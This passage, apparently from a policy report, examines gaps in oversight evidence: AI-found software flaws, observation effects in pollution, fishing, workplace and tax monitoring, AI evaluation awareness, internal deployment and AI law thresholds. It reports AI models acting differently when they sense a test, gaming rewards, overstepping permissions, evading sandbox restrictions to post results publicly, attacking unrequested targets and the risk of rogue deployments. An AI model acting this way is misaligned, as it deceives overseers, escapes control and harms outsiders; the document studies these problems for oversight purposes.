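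Applying the 94.2 per cent to the 31,590 suspected flaws that the firms had not reviewed would be risky. Anthropic sends the most serious ones for review first, and the model may be more or less accurate about the rest. Anthropic made a similar assumption in May. Reviewers had confirmed 62.4 per cent of the 1,752 suspected flaws they checked as high or critical, and Anthropic applied that rate to all 6,202 in those categories to predict that nearly 3,900 would be confirmed as such.

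Most of the flaws are familiar kinds. About two-thirds of the CVE entries on the dashboard involve mistakes in handling memory, such as writing data outside the space reserved for it. Others involve faulty login checks or failures to verify that a message or certificate is genuine. The affected software includes the Linux kernel, the office suite LibreOffice and the database PostgreSQL. One flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library used on billions of devices, could have let an attacker run a fake bank website that looked legitimate.

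People now seem able to find examples of these familiar mistakes that they previously missed. Several of the Firefox flaws appear only when distant parts of the browser interact in an unusual way. Others are in the barrier that isolates web pages from the rest of the browser. Mozilla says fuzzers have great difficulty there and AI analysis covers much more. This comparison is tentative because the dashboard gives details only for flaws whose confidentiality period has ended, and Mozilla calls its choice of examples "somewhat arbitrary".

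The new searches also covered only some software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations in June, and the company describes the scanned open-source projects as ones that underpin much of the internet. A small company's booking system may have no recorded AI-discovered flaws because nobody has scanned it. If people compared raw counts of flaws, Firefox would look much more dangerous than it did in 2025, although Mozilla had made it safer by fixing them.

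### Found but not fixed

Most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic has reported do not yet have a known fix, according to the May figures in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws known to be fixed | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |

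In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) found it strange that almost none of the flaws had fixes and objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without giving details. Anthropic had said that many reports were recent, that it had probably missed some fixes, and that maintainers were overwhelmed and some had asked it to slow down.

The first of these reasons has become weaker. Even if all 629 fixes were for flaws reported by May, most of those 1,596 would still have had no known fix more than five months later, unless many of the reports were duplicates. The shortage of maintainers could plausibly explain this. Mozilla needed more than 100 people to write and review its fixes, and few volunteer projects have that many. Maintainers may also consider many of the flaws minor. Outside firms never checked 3,225 of the 5,087 reports, and some of those may be false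 alarms.

Anthropic now publishes a coded fingerprint of each finding so that outsiders can later check that it has not altered the details. This partly answers Schneier, but outsiders still cannot judge whether a flaw is real until they see the details.

### When everyone uses the same tools

Rediscovery has become far more common in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Willy Tarreau, a developer who handles the kernel's security reports, says that duplicate reports from different people now arrive daily, which never happened before (quoted in Willison, 2026). He also says that reports rose from two or three a week about two years earlier to between five and ten a day, and that most are now correct.

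In the 2017 data, a second report of an Android flaw arrived on average about a month and a half after the first. *Security bugs*, the Linux kernel's guide for people who report flaws, now warns that several researchers often use AI to find the same flaw on the same day. It therefore tells readers to treat any flaw they find using AI as already public.

So much overlap shows that the searchers' tools find some flaws very reliably, but it is little evidence about flaws that those tools can't find. In TechRadar's *'Almost entirely unmanageable'*, Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, blames the duplicates on "different people finding the same things with the same tools". The proofreading argument might suggest that so much overlap means few flaws are left, but it fits poorly here because these searchers are more like people running the same spellchecker.

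Anthropic's searches also overlapped with one another. Its *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company lowered three of its totals in November, mainly because many of the flaws it had reported were duplicates of its other findings.

### What attackers use and what defenders detect

A list of flaws that attackers are known to have used leaves out even more. A flaw gets on the list only if a defender notices an attack and works out how the attacker got in. Yearly counts of attacks on zero-day flaws can therefore rise because attackers use more of these flaws or because defenders detect more of the attacks. Defenders also have many more chances to notice a break-in that affects thousands of computers than one that targets a few people, so the known cases probably overrepresent large attacks.

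Direct evidence about undetected cases is rare and tends to come from leaks. A group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA). Herr and colleagues report that the leak included five serious flaws, only one of which had been fixed after someone discovered it in use. A list of known attacks compiled just before the leak would have omitted the other four. The researchers warn against treating one in five as a general rate, because nobody outside the NSA knows how many flaws it held or whether these were typical.

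Heartbleed, another example, was in OpenSSL for more than two years before anyone reported it. Ablon and Bogart write that there are no known cases of attackers using it in that time, though many people suspect that some did. The absence of known cases is only weak evidence that nobody used it, since zero-day attacks can be hard to detect.

### Are hidden flaws harder to exploit?

The remaining flaws might matter less than their number suggests. If experts overlooked a flaw for 20 years, attackers probably had trouble finding it too, and it may be awkward to exploit. Mozilla's experience partly supports this. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, but it does not usually check whether an attacker could exploit a flaw in practice. A single serious flaw is rarely enough to take over Firefox, because an attacker generally has to combine flaws to get through the browser's several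 layers of defence.

Mozilla's logs also contain many failed attempts by the models to get past one of these layers with an approach that had worked for human researchers until Mozilla redesigned that part of the browser. These failures are better evidence of safety than an empty list of flaws, because they show that a capable searcher looked there and found no way through.

However, RAND's data give little reason to think that long-hidden flaws are hard to exploit. Half of the exploits in the collection took 22 days or less to develop, and development time did not appear to affect how long a flaw stayed undisclosed. But the collection contained only flaws for which somebody had built an exploit, so it would have left out any that are useless to attackers. The study therefore cannot show how dangerous a typical hidden flaw is.

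Bugcrowd's figures are evidence against the objection, since its researchers rediscovered the most severe flaws least often. The flaws not yet found could therefore include a higher share of severe ones, although a severe flaw may be difficult to use.

How hard a flaw is to find also depends on the tools available. Anthropic says models like Mythos Preview greatly reduce the time and cost of finding and exploiting flaws, and in May it expected other companies to develop similar models soon. Linux researchers using AI already find the same flaws, often within a day of each other. Attackers with comparable models could therefore find many of the flaws that Anthropic has reported but maintainers have not yet fixed.

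## Do people, companies and AI models behave differently when observed?

A factory manager, a fishing crew or an AI model may act differently when someone is looking, while a security flaw stays the same. Unlike selection bias, this observation effect can change the result for the same case.

Random sampling removes selection bias, but it doesn't stop businesses from behaving differently when they are monitored. Suppose that 15 per cent of a city's 100 AI deployments would be harmful if nobody monitored them, and that an overseer picks 60 to monitor at random. Each business knows whether it was picked, and a third of the monitored businesses with a harmful deployment fix it before the overseer looks. The overseer then finds 6 harmful deployments among the 60 (10 per cent), while 6 of the other 40 (15 per cent) are harmful. Monitoring a larger random sample would reduce the margin of error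 but would not correct this underestimate.

The effect of observation depends partly on whether subjects know when they will be examined. If businesses know that an overseer reads their logs one day in six but can't tell which day, they can't behave well on that day alone. The monitoring may still improve their behavior, but it will do so every day, so the sampled days will fairly represent the others.

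### Air pollution on monitored days

American counties have to meet legal limits on fine particles in the air. To save money, many monitoring sites measure particles only every sixth day, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the dates a year ahead. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite readings to compare pollution on monitored and unmonitored days near 1,193 of these sites between 2001 and 2013.

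Pollution was 1.6 per cent higher on unmonitored days, a gap about as large as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. Hardly anything else that affects pollution follows the monitoring schedule's six-day cycle, so the monitored days are almost as good as randomly chosen. Zou found no gap in places where nobody had a reason to respond to the schedule, which were the areas around sites that monitored every day and around more than 800 monitors that mostly followed the same schedule but measured pollutants with no legal limit.

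When a monitoring site closed, the gap in nearby pollution between monitored and unmonitored days disappeared, because pollution rose on the days that would have been monitored and hardly changed on the others. This suggests that people had been cutting pollution on monitored days rather than postponing it until the monitor was off.

The gap exceeded 7 per cent if a county's particle level in the previous month had been above the annual limit, and was close to zero if the level had been far below it. The record was therefore least accurate for the counties most at risk of breaking the rules, where a gap of 7 per cent means that the monitored days understate average pollution by more than 5 per cent.

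Local governments seem to have contributed. On monitored days, they were 10 per cent more likely to issue public air quality warnings, which ask people to drive less and save energy. Zou estimates that monitoring influenced only about 100 of 6,232 warnings, so other measures must account for much of the gap. At sites that monitored every third day, the gap was below 0.3 per cent and not statistically significant.

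The EPA's inspector general has since reported larger differences. According to Oil & Gas Watch's *EPA study* (2026), soot levels were about 4 per cent higher when some daily monitors were offline, and 9 per cent higher at sites that measured every third day. This is weaker evidence of an observation effect, because monitors do not go offline at random. If an agency switched one off on a day when it expected high soot levels, the difference would be due to selection bias.

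### Fishing with an observer on board

Some fishing boats carry observers who record the catch, including the fish the crew throws back. *Review of methodologies for detecting an observer effect in commercial fisheries data* (Duarte and Cadrin, 2024) distinguishes two ways data from observed trips can be biased. A deployment effect occurs when the programme puts observers on unrepresentative boats, which is selection bias. An observer effect occurs when a crew fishes differently because an observer is there.

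Comparing the average observed trip with the average unobserved one doesn't separate the observer effect from the deployment effect. In simulations that contained only a deployment effect, the simplest tests wrongly reported an observer effect at least 75 per cent of the time. Better tests compare trips by the same boat, checking whether an observed trip differs from the one just before or after it more than two consecutive unobserved trips usually differ from each other.

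Duarte and Cadrin then applied five tests to real landings from New England trawlers. One test indicated that boats landed 38 per cent less on observed trips, while the other four found no significant effect. Those four results are not strong evidence that crews behaved normally, because in the simulations even the most sensitive tests usually missed a 10 per cent change in at least a third of runs.

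Data from Greenland provide clearer evidence that skippers report differently when observed. Skippers there must log the weight of the fish they discard from each haul. *Fishery observers address arctic fishery discards* (Snyder and Erbaugh, 2020) analysed about 130,000 hauls from 2012 to 2018, matching observed hauls with unobserved ones that had the same vessel, year, species, gear and licence holder. Skippers reported 36 to 39 kg more discards per haul when an observer was on board. Matching lowered the estimate by 6.5 to 8.8 kg, which suggests that selection explained only a small part of the original difference.

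In this case, skippers reported more discards when an observer was aboard. Greenland bans most discarding, and Snyder and Erbaugh conclude that skippers under-report it when they are alone. If observers had mainly deterred crews from discarding, the reported weight would have fallen. Crews may also have discarded somewhat less under observation, in which case the true under-reporting would be larger than the gap in reported weight between observed and unobserved hauls. The logbooks don't show whether they did, because nobody independently weighed the discards on unobserved hauls.

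Statistical corrections handle selection better than they handle changed behaviour. *Beyond the observer's gaze* (Duarte, 2026), a dissertation on the New England fishery, found that several estimation methods worked well when observers were on unrepresentative boats. When crews responded to an observer by changing where or how they fished, the estimates of both catch and discards were biased. Giving some observed trips more weight can make up for a shortage of one type of boat, but it cannot reveal what crews do only when no observer is present. In 2021 the fishery's managers raised their monitoring target to 100 per cent of trips, using cameras as well as people.

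### Workplaces after an inspection

An examination can also change behaviour long after the examiner leaves. Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety regulator chose some companies in dangerous industries for inspection at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of them with 409 similar companies that were eligible but not chosen. Levine (2012), in testimony to Congress under the same title, reported that inspected companies had 9.4 per cent fewer injuries and 26 per cent lower injury costs. The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period studied.

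The team counted injuries from insurance claims because inspections also change what companies record. Inspectors often find injury logs incomplete and order companies to keep fuller ones, so a company can appear to become more dangerous after an inspection. In the late 1980s, the federal regulator fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor records. Reported injury rates at very large manufacturing plants then more than doubled.

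A later study of federal inspections found an effect of similar size. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) used another programme that assigned some inspections at random, and estimated that each inspection led to 9 per cent fewer serious injuries over the next five years.

A random sample of workplaces therefore stops being representative once inspectors have visited it. By the Californian estimate, for every 100 injuries at companies after an inspection, similar uninspected companies have about 110. That estimate comes from single-site companies with at least ten employees in hazardous industries, and may not apply elsewhere. Levine also points out that the study did not measure how the threat of inspection affects other workplaces. If the threat made the comparison companies safer too, the 9.4 per cent estimate understates how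 much safety depends on having inspectors at all.

### Misreporting when audits become rarer

Tax data provide some evidence about that threat. The IRS audited about 1 per cent of individual American tax returns in 2008, but only 0.5 per cent in 2014. Plumley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) used random audits for tax years 2006 to 2015 to test whether taxpayers responded to such changes, and reported the results in an IRS working paper, *The Comprehensive General Indirect Effect of Auditing Individual Income Tax Returns*. They compared the misreporting on each return with the audit rate for that type of return three years earlier, because news of audits takes time to spread.

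When the audit rate fell by one percentage point, misreporting of income that the IRS finds hard to check, such as self-employment income, rose by about $392 per return. Misreporting of wages, which employers report separately, rose by only $36. But a higher audit rate went with about $95 more misreporting each of deductions and tax credits, perhaps because people who report their income more honestly look for other ways to reduce their tax. Plumley and colleagues estimate that each dollar spent on audits brings in about $3 from the people audited and another $5 to $20 from everyone else.

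The study is less conclusive than the Californian one because nobody assigned audit rates at random. Audit rates fell for most types of taxpayer over the same years, and the model does not fully account for other changes from year to year, so those changes may have caused part of the rise in misreporting. The random audits also miss much of the income that wealthy taxpayers hide, so the study provides little evidence about how the threat of an audit affects them.

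The evidence on pollution, workplaces and tax shows that a monitored group's good record can be partly a result of the monitoring. An overseer therefore cannot assume that unmonitored cases have the same record, even if the two groups started out identical. The difference is likely to be largest for firms that are legally exempt, since they face neither inspections nor the threat of them. If an overseer cuts inspections after finding few problems, problems may become more common, because the inspections may have been preventing them.

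### Can AI models tell a test from real use?

An AI model may respond differently if something in its instructions or surroundings suggests a test. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness". In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this ability in 12 models, using 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model several questions about a transcript, such as whether the conversation seemed spontaneous or planned, and combined the answers into a score.

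The results are AUROCs, where AUROC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen test transcript a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect recognition would give 1. The models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones. The best was Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced with more capable models.

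These figures depend on the method. Questions that worked well for one model could be nearly useless for another, so the researchers chose a separate set for each. They also found that models from all three companies rated transcripts written by Claude as more like real use. A study that ignores this could measure who wrote the transcripts instead of what it meant to measure.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, therefore distinguishes prompted awareness from unprompted awareness, where the model mentions a test in its reasoning or answer without being asked. Counting unprompted mentions gives only a lower bound on how often the model recognises a test, because it may do so without writing it down.

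*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of each of six models, with an AUROC above 0.7. This shows that the models contain information about whether a prompt is a test, though that information may not affect their behavior.

### Do models act on the difference?

There is now experimental evidence that some AI models behave differently in tests, which the workshop participants whom Rao and colleagues consulted in 2025 could only suspect. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes research in which models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned explicitly about being tested, and could take more when researchers removed that reasoning. Li and colleagues cite three other groups that changed a model's safety-related behaviour by altering its internal representation of being in a test.

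Experiments that alter a model's internal activity are more informative than observations that models behave well in tests they recognise, since the tests that are easiest to recognise might also be the easiest to pass. But the alterations may have side effects. The experiments also take place inside tests, so they do not measure how far the model's behaviour in ordinary use differs from its test results.

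Models that are better at recognising tests do not always change their behaviour more. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) studied 37 open models and found that how well a model detects a test, how much its behaviour changes, and how easily researchers can control the effect may diverge substantially. An overseer therefore can't use a model's AUROC for detecting tests to work out how much to discount its safety results.

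The bias can also run in either direction. As *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) explains, a model that recognises a test of its values and behaves well for that reason will look safer than it is. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may instead do things it would avoid if the consequences were real, and so look more dangerous than it is. In that investigation, most models considered, in a majority of their runs, whether internet services were simulated. Many runs contained statements both that a service was real and that it was simulated, which makes it hard to know which belief the model acted on.

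### Making tests resemble real use

Testers can remove some of the clues that a model is being tested, such as an unrealistic computer environment, but the task itself can also be a clue. According to the AI Security Institute's case study, many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes work that models probably do not yet do. A well-informed model given such work could therefore reasonably suspect a test, however realistic the details were.

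For everyday risks, developers can build tests from real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took ChatGPT conversations with an older OpenAI model, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user. A new model wrote the next reply, and an automated grader checked it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After OpenAI released the new model, the team ran the same checks on its real conversations. In the simulations, the new model reasoned about being tested far less often than in traditional tests, and about as often as in real use.

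When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half between models, the simulations correctly predicted the direction of the change 84 per cent of the time. For the categories that OpenAI's usual tests also covered, the simulations were right 92 per cent of the time and the usual tests 54 per cent, little better than chance. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulations did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's, partly because many rates barely changed.

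Williams and colleagues' worst prediction for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the rewards used in training. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, especially in the tools available to the model. With a perfect copy of the real environment, they estimate that their largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

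Like the satellite readings of air pollution, checks of real conversations after release measure behaviour outside the test. But the satellite readings did not come from the local governments under scrutiny, whereas OpenAI held the conversations and designed the grader. The study also left out business customers, software that connects to the models directly, temporary chats, and people who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. The simulations may have reduced the observation effect, but selection could still bias their results if models behave differently in the conversations left out.

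## How do AI models used only inside companies differ from released ones?

OpenAI could check its simulations against real conversations only after it had released each model. By the time a developer releases a model, its staff have often been using it for weeks to write code, analyse experiments and help train later models. Using a model inside the developer's own organisation is called internal deployment, whether or not the developer also releases it.

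*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) reports that Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that found hundreds of flaws in Firefox, was available inside the company for at least six weeks before Anthropic announced it. Outside testers may not see a model until late in the period of internal use. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit, asked developers whether outsiders had completed their safety tests before or after broad internal deployment, and the answers included both.

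### Configuration, access and stakes

In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) argue that internal models differ from released ones in how companies configure them, what access people and models have, and what is at stake in the work.

A released model normally refuses harmful requests, and filters check its conversations. Inside the company, researchers often use "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026) that companies build filters as part of releasing a model, so staff may use the model before its filters exist. But Kwon and Casper do not estimate how much internal work runs with reduced safeguards, and a company can also add safeguards for internal use, as OpenAI did in 2026 after an unreleased model misbehaved.

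Customers reach a model through an interface that limits what they can do and records their activity. Inside the company, an employee may be able to rewrite the model's standing instructions, and the model may have permission to change company code, start training runs or direct other AI systems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports, for example, that when the company replayed some earlier internal sessions, the model tried, without good reason, to log in to computing resources that belonged to other employees. The limits on its permissions stopped it. The difference is partly one of degree, because customers can also give a released coding agent wide access to their own systems, though not to the developer's next model.

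Between August and October 2026, a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI. Estimates of the new pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when the team included other companies' models. The size of the effect is uncertain, but internal models do appear to be shaping their successors. If an internal model introduced a fault into a later model's training, the fault could reach everyone who used that later model.

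Internal failures can also harm outsiders directly. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes agents attacking targets nobody had asked them to attack. He says that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but that similar, less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

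### How far ahead are the internal models?

Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models that are "far more powerful" than their public ones, according to *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November. The article draws on more than two dozen unnamed sources, who also said that the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

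Some of the internal models' abilities are public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped prove hundreds of other mathematical results. These achievements show that the internal models are very capable, but measuring the gap between them and the public models would require giving the public models the same problems, with the same computing power and human help.

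In their replies to Axios, the companies discussed safety but not the size of the gap between their internal and released models. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." It added that its responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models, and that it may slow down or hold back even when that puts it at a disadvantage. It also said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

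The gap between internal and released models may grow even if companies do not hold models back for longer. If METR's central estimate is right, a six-week lead now represents about as much progress on well-defined tasks as a twelve-week lead used to. Patel expects the delays to lengthen too, because preparing a model for release takes staff away from building the next one. But a company that depends on income from customers also has an incentive to keep releasing its best models.

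### Does a public model's good record carry over?

An internal model usually shares training methods with the company's public models, so it may well behave in similar ways. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of AI agents at four companies, based on public documents, private company reports and METR's own tests. On hard tasks, agents routinely acted deceptively or went beyond what the user had allowed, to finish the task or appear to finish it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. If a public model behaves badly, the company has good reason to check for the same behavior in internal models it trained similarly.

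A public model's good behaviour is weaker evidence, because it may depend on what the model is unable to do. OpenAI learned this from a model it had designed to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models had stayed within the restrictions on their computing environment at least partly because they gave up when they ran into one, but this model often kept trying. During one test, it was told to post results only on an internal messaging service. After about an hour, it found a way around the restrictions and posted the results on a public website. OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed this kind of behaviour.

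Longer tasks and weaker safeguards can matter even if two models have the same tendencies. In this hypothetical example, both models attempt an unauthorised action once per 100,000 steps.

| | Released model | Internal model |
|---|---|---|
| Steps per task | 100 | 2,000 |
| Tasks with an attempt | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Attempts that safeguards stop | 90% | 50% |
| Tasks with a successful attempt | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
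| Tasks per day | 10 million | 20,000 |
| Successful attempts per day | 1,000 | 200 |

An overseer who applied the released model's failure rate to the internal model's 20,000 tasks would expect 2 successful attempts a day instead of 200. The released model still has more failures in total because it handles so many more tasks. But in the table, a wrongly sent email and a corrupted training run each count as one failure.

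Releasing a model also produces evidence that purely internal use does not. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR found the published evidence inadequate and said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone. It agreed because of what people had learned since the model's release, including METR's own test results and the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field. That lack of reports would have been very weak evidence if the model had been used only inside the company.

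### Are internal users easier to supervise?

Internal deployment has safety advantages. The users are employees whom the company can identify and train, and few are likely to try to trick a model into helping with a crime. A company can also quickly withdraw a model from its own staff. OpenAI argues that it caught the long-running model's behaviour because internal use was limited and monitored. It paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, improved the model's training and added a monitor that reviews whole sessions instead of single actions. In the replayed sessions, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since restoring access.

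This is good evidence that close supervision can find faults that tests miss. But OpenAI ran the model, designed the safeguards and judged the results itself. It also could not undo all the effects of the model's public post, which gave results from a contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other entrants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

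The group of users may also be larger than the company intends. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes how unauthorised people reportedly reached Mythos Preview in April 2026 through access that Anthropic had given a contractor. Choosing trustworthy employees mainly reduces deliberate misuse, and does less to limit what a model does on its own during a days-long task, when nobody may be watching each step.

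The best outside evidence on such actions comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used and monitored them. METR examined whether the agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a determined effort by the company to shut it down.

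METR expected this reassurance to weaken substantially within months as models improved. It also depended partly on monitors being able to read the reasoning that the most advanced models had to write out to do hard tasks. Mills's unnamed sources said in November that the most advanced internal models were showing less of this reasoning.

### What the law requires

The laws of California, New York and the European Union all address internal use to some extent, but most of the information they require comes from the developer. Kwon and Casper compared the laws as they stood in January 2026.

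| | Does internal use count? | What the authorities receive | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models | Probably, if the developer puts a system into service for its own use | A high-level account of the developer's safety processes, and possibly a detailed report on the model | Serious incidents, even if the developer never releases the model |
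| California's SB 53 | Yes, for large developers | Confidential summaries of risks from internal use every quarter | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Yes, for large developers | The same summaries, and a register of developers | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

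The EU position is the least settled. The Act exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper argue that this should not cover a company that uses AI to speed up its commercial development. The code requires a detailed report when a developer places a model on the market, so Kwon and Casper expect regulators to receive mainly the high-level account for models that stay inside the company. Maheshwari and colleagues instead read the code as requiring risk reports on internal use. The Act's introductory text gives their reading some support, because it treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service.

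The California and New York laws are almost identical on internal use. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also review those assessments when they decide to use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines "extensively". Developers must publish a report on an individual model only when they release it.

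A quarterly summary can also go out of date quickly. Suppose a company assesses a model in January, then spends February training it further on company code and connecting it to new tools. By March the model may be much more capable, but the company decides whether the changes are large enough to require a new disclosure. The states receive summaries instead of test data, and neither law sets up an independent check of those summaries. California does protect some employees who report safety concerns, and their reports may be the most likely way for an outsider to learn that a summary is wrong.

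Two versions of one company report show how much a summary's wording can matter. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in the private version, which METR read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

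### Outside evaluators inside the laboratories

METR could make that comparison only because Anthropic chose to give it access. The company committed to "embedded evaluators" in September 2026, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. This is in line with a voluntary White House accord that Anthropic and other developers signed. Amodei wants evaluators to report incidents, check whether companies keep their safety commitments, and examine both the finished models and how companies train them. He compares them to the supervisors whom bank regulators sometimes place inside banks.

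These evaluators still depend on the company. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's report on Anthropic's pace of research, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose the removals and publish its main conclusions.

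Any participant in the study of four companies could also withdraw silently before approving the use of its private information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and then left. If a company with worrying results had done so, the published findings would have given too favourable a picture of the industry. METR also says its need for good relations with the companies affected its judgement about which redactions to challenge.

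A law could remove the option to withdraw. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (November 2026) proposed legislation that would include embedded evaluators, mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, and limits on the speed of development. Companies would have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days at first, before using a new model to help build a more capable one. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) approves of Amodei's position that states should remain free in most areas to set stricter rules than any federal law.

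Patel would go further and require a company to release a model to the public for at least 90 days before using it to build a successor. He argues that a model too dangerous for the public is also too dangerous to develop the next generation of AI, because the laboratory needs every safeguard that the public needs. This argument is only partly convincing. A model that strangers could trick into helping with a biological weapon may be much safer among vetted employees, though Patel is right that vetting employees does not stop a model from misbehaving on its own.

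His rule would let many more people examine the most capable models before those models shaped their successors. But the public would be using a version with safeguards on to do customers' tasks. Ninety days of public use would reveal a lot about habits that come from training, but much less about how the same model behaves when it has permission to start training runs.

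## Which companies and products fall outside AI audits, registers and tests?

The laws of California and New York cover internal models only at the largest developers, and similar limits apply when a model is used outside the company that built it. A recruiter, a hospital or a hobbyist may use the model in ways its developer never tested. Whether anyone examines that use depends on the computing power used to train the model, the developer's revenue, the product's purpose and the terms of the customer's contract.

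### Limits on computing power and revenue

Lawmakers who want to cover the most capable models need a criterion that developers can apply before release. They have mostly chosen training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model that can generate language, images or video generally counts as general-purpose under EU law if its training used more than 10^23 operations. Above 10^25, the law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and its developer must test it, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents.

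California's law sets its limit at 10^26 operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), ten times the EU's limit. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure as California. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations therefore has to meet the EU's safety requirements but is exempt from both state laws.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10^23 operations for basic duties, over 10^25 for safety duties | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 |
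| Developer's yearly revenue | No minimum | Over $500 million for the full duties | Over $500 million for the full duties |
| Product categories | Separate rules for "high-risk" uses, from December 2027 | None | None |
| Notable exemptions | Some paperwork for open-source models without systemic risk | None for universities | Academic research at New York universities, and a public-private research consortium |

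A developer that exceeds the compute limit but not the revenue limit has lighter duties in both states. It must report critical safety incidents and publish basic facts about each model, such as its release date and intended uses. It does not have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk or summarise its risk assessments.

The revenue of affiliated companies counts too, so a rich company cannot avoid the law by training its models in a small subsidiary. But revenue is a poor guide to the size of a start-up funded by investors. A company could raise $2 billion, train a model above the limit and still have earned almost nothing the year before. New York's original law would have covered it, because it counted a developer's spending on computing. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that amendments signed in March 2026 replaced that measure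 with revenue.

The same amendments removed models made by distillation, which means training a new, usually smaller, model to imitate a more capable one. If a company trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and distils it into a smaller one with 10^25, the small model may keep much of the large one's ability, but its own training uses far less computing power than New York's limit.

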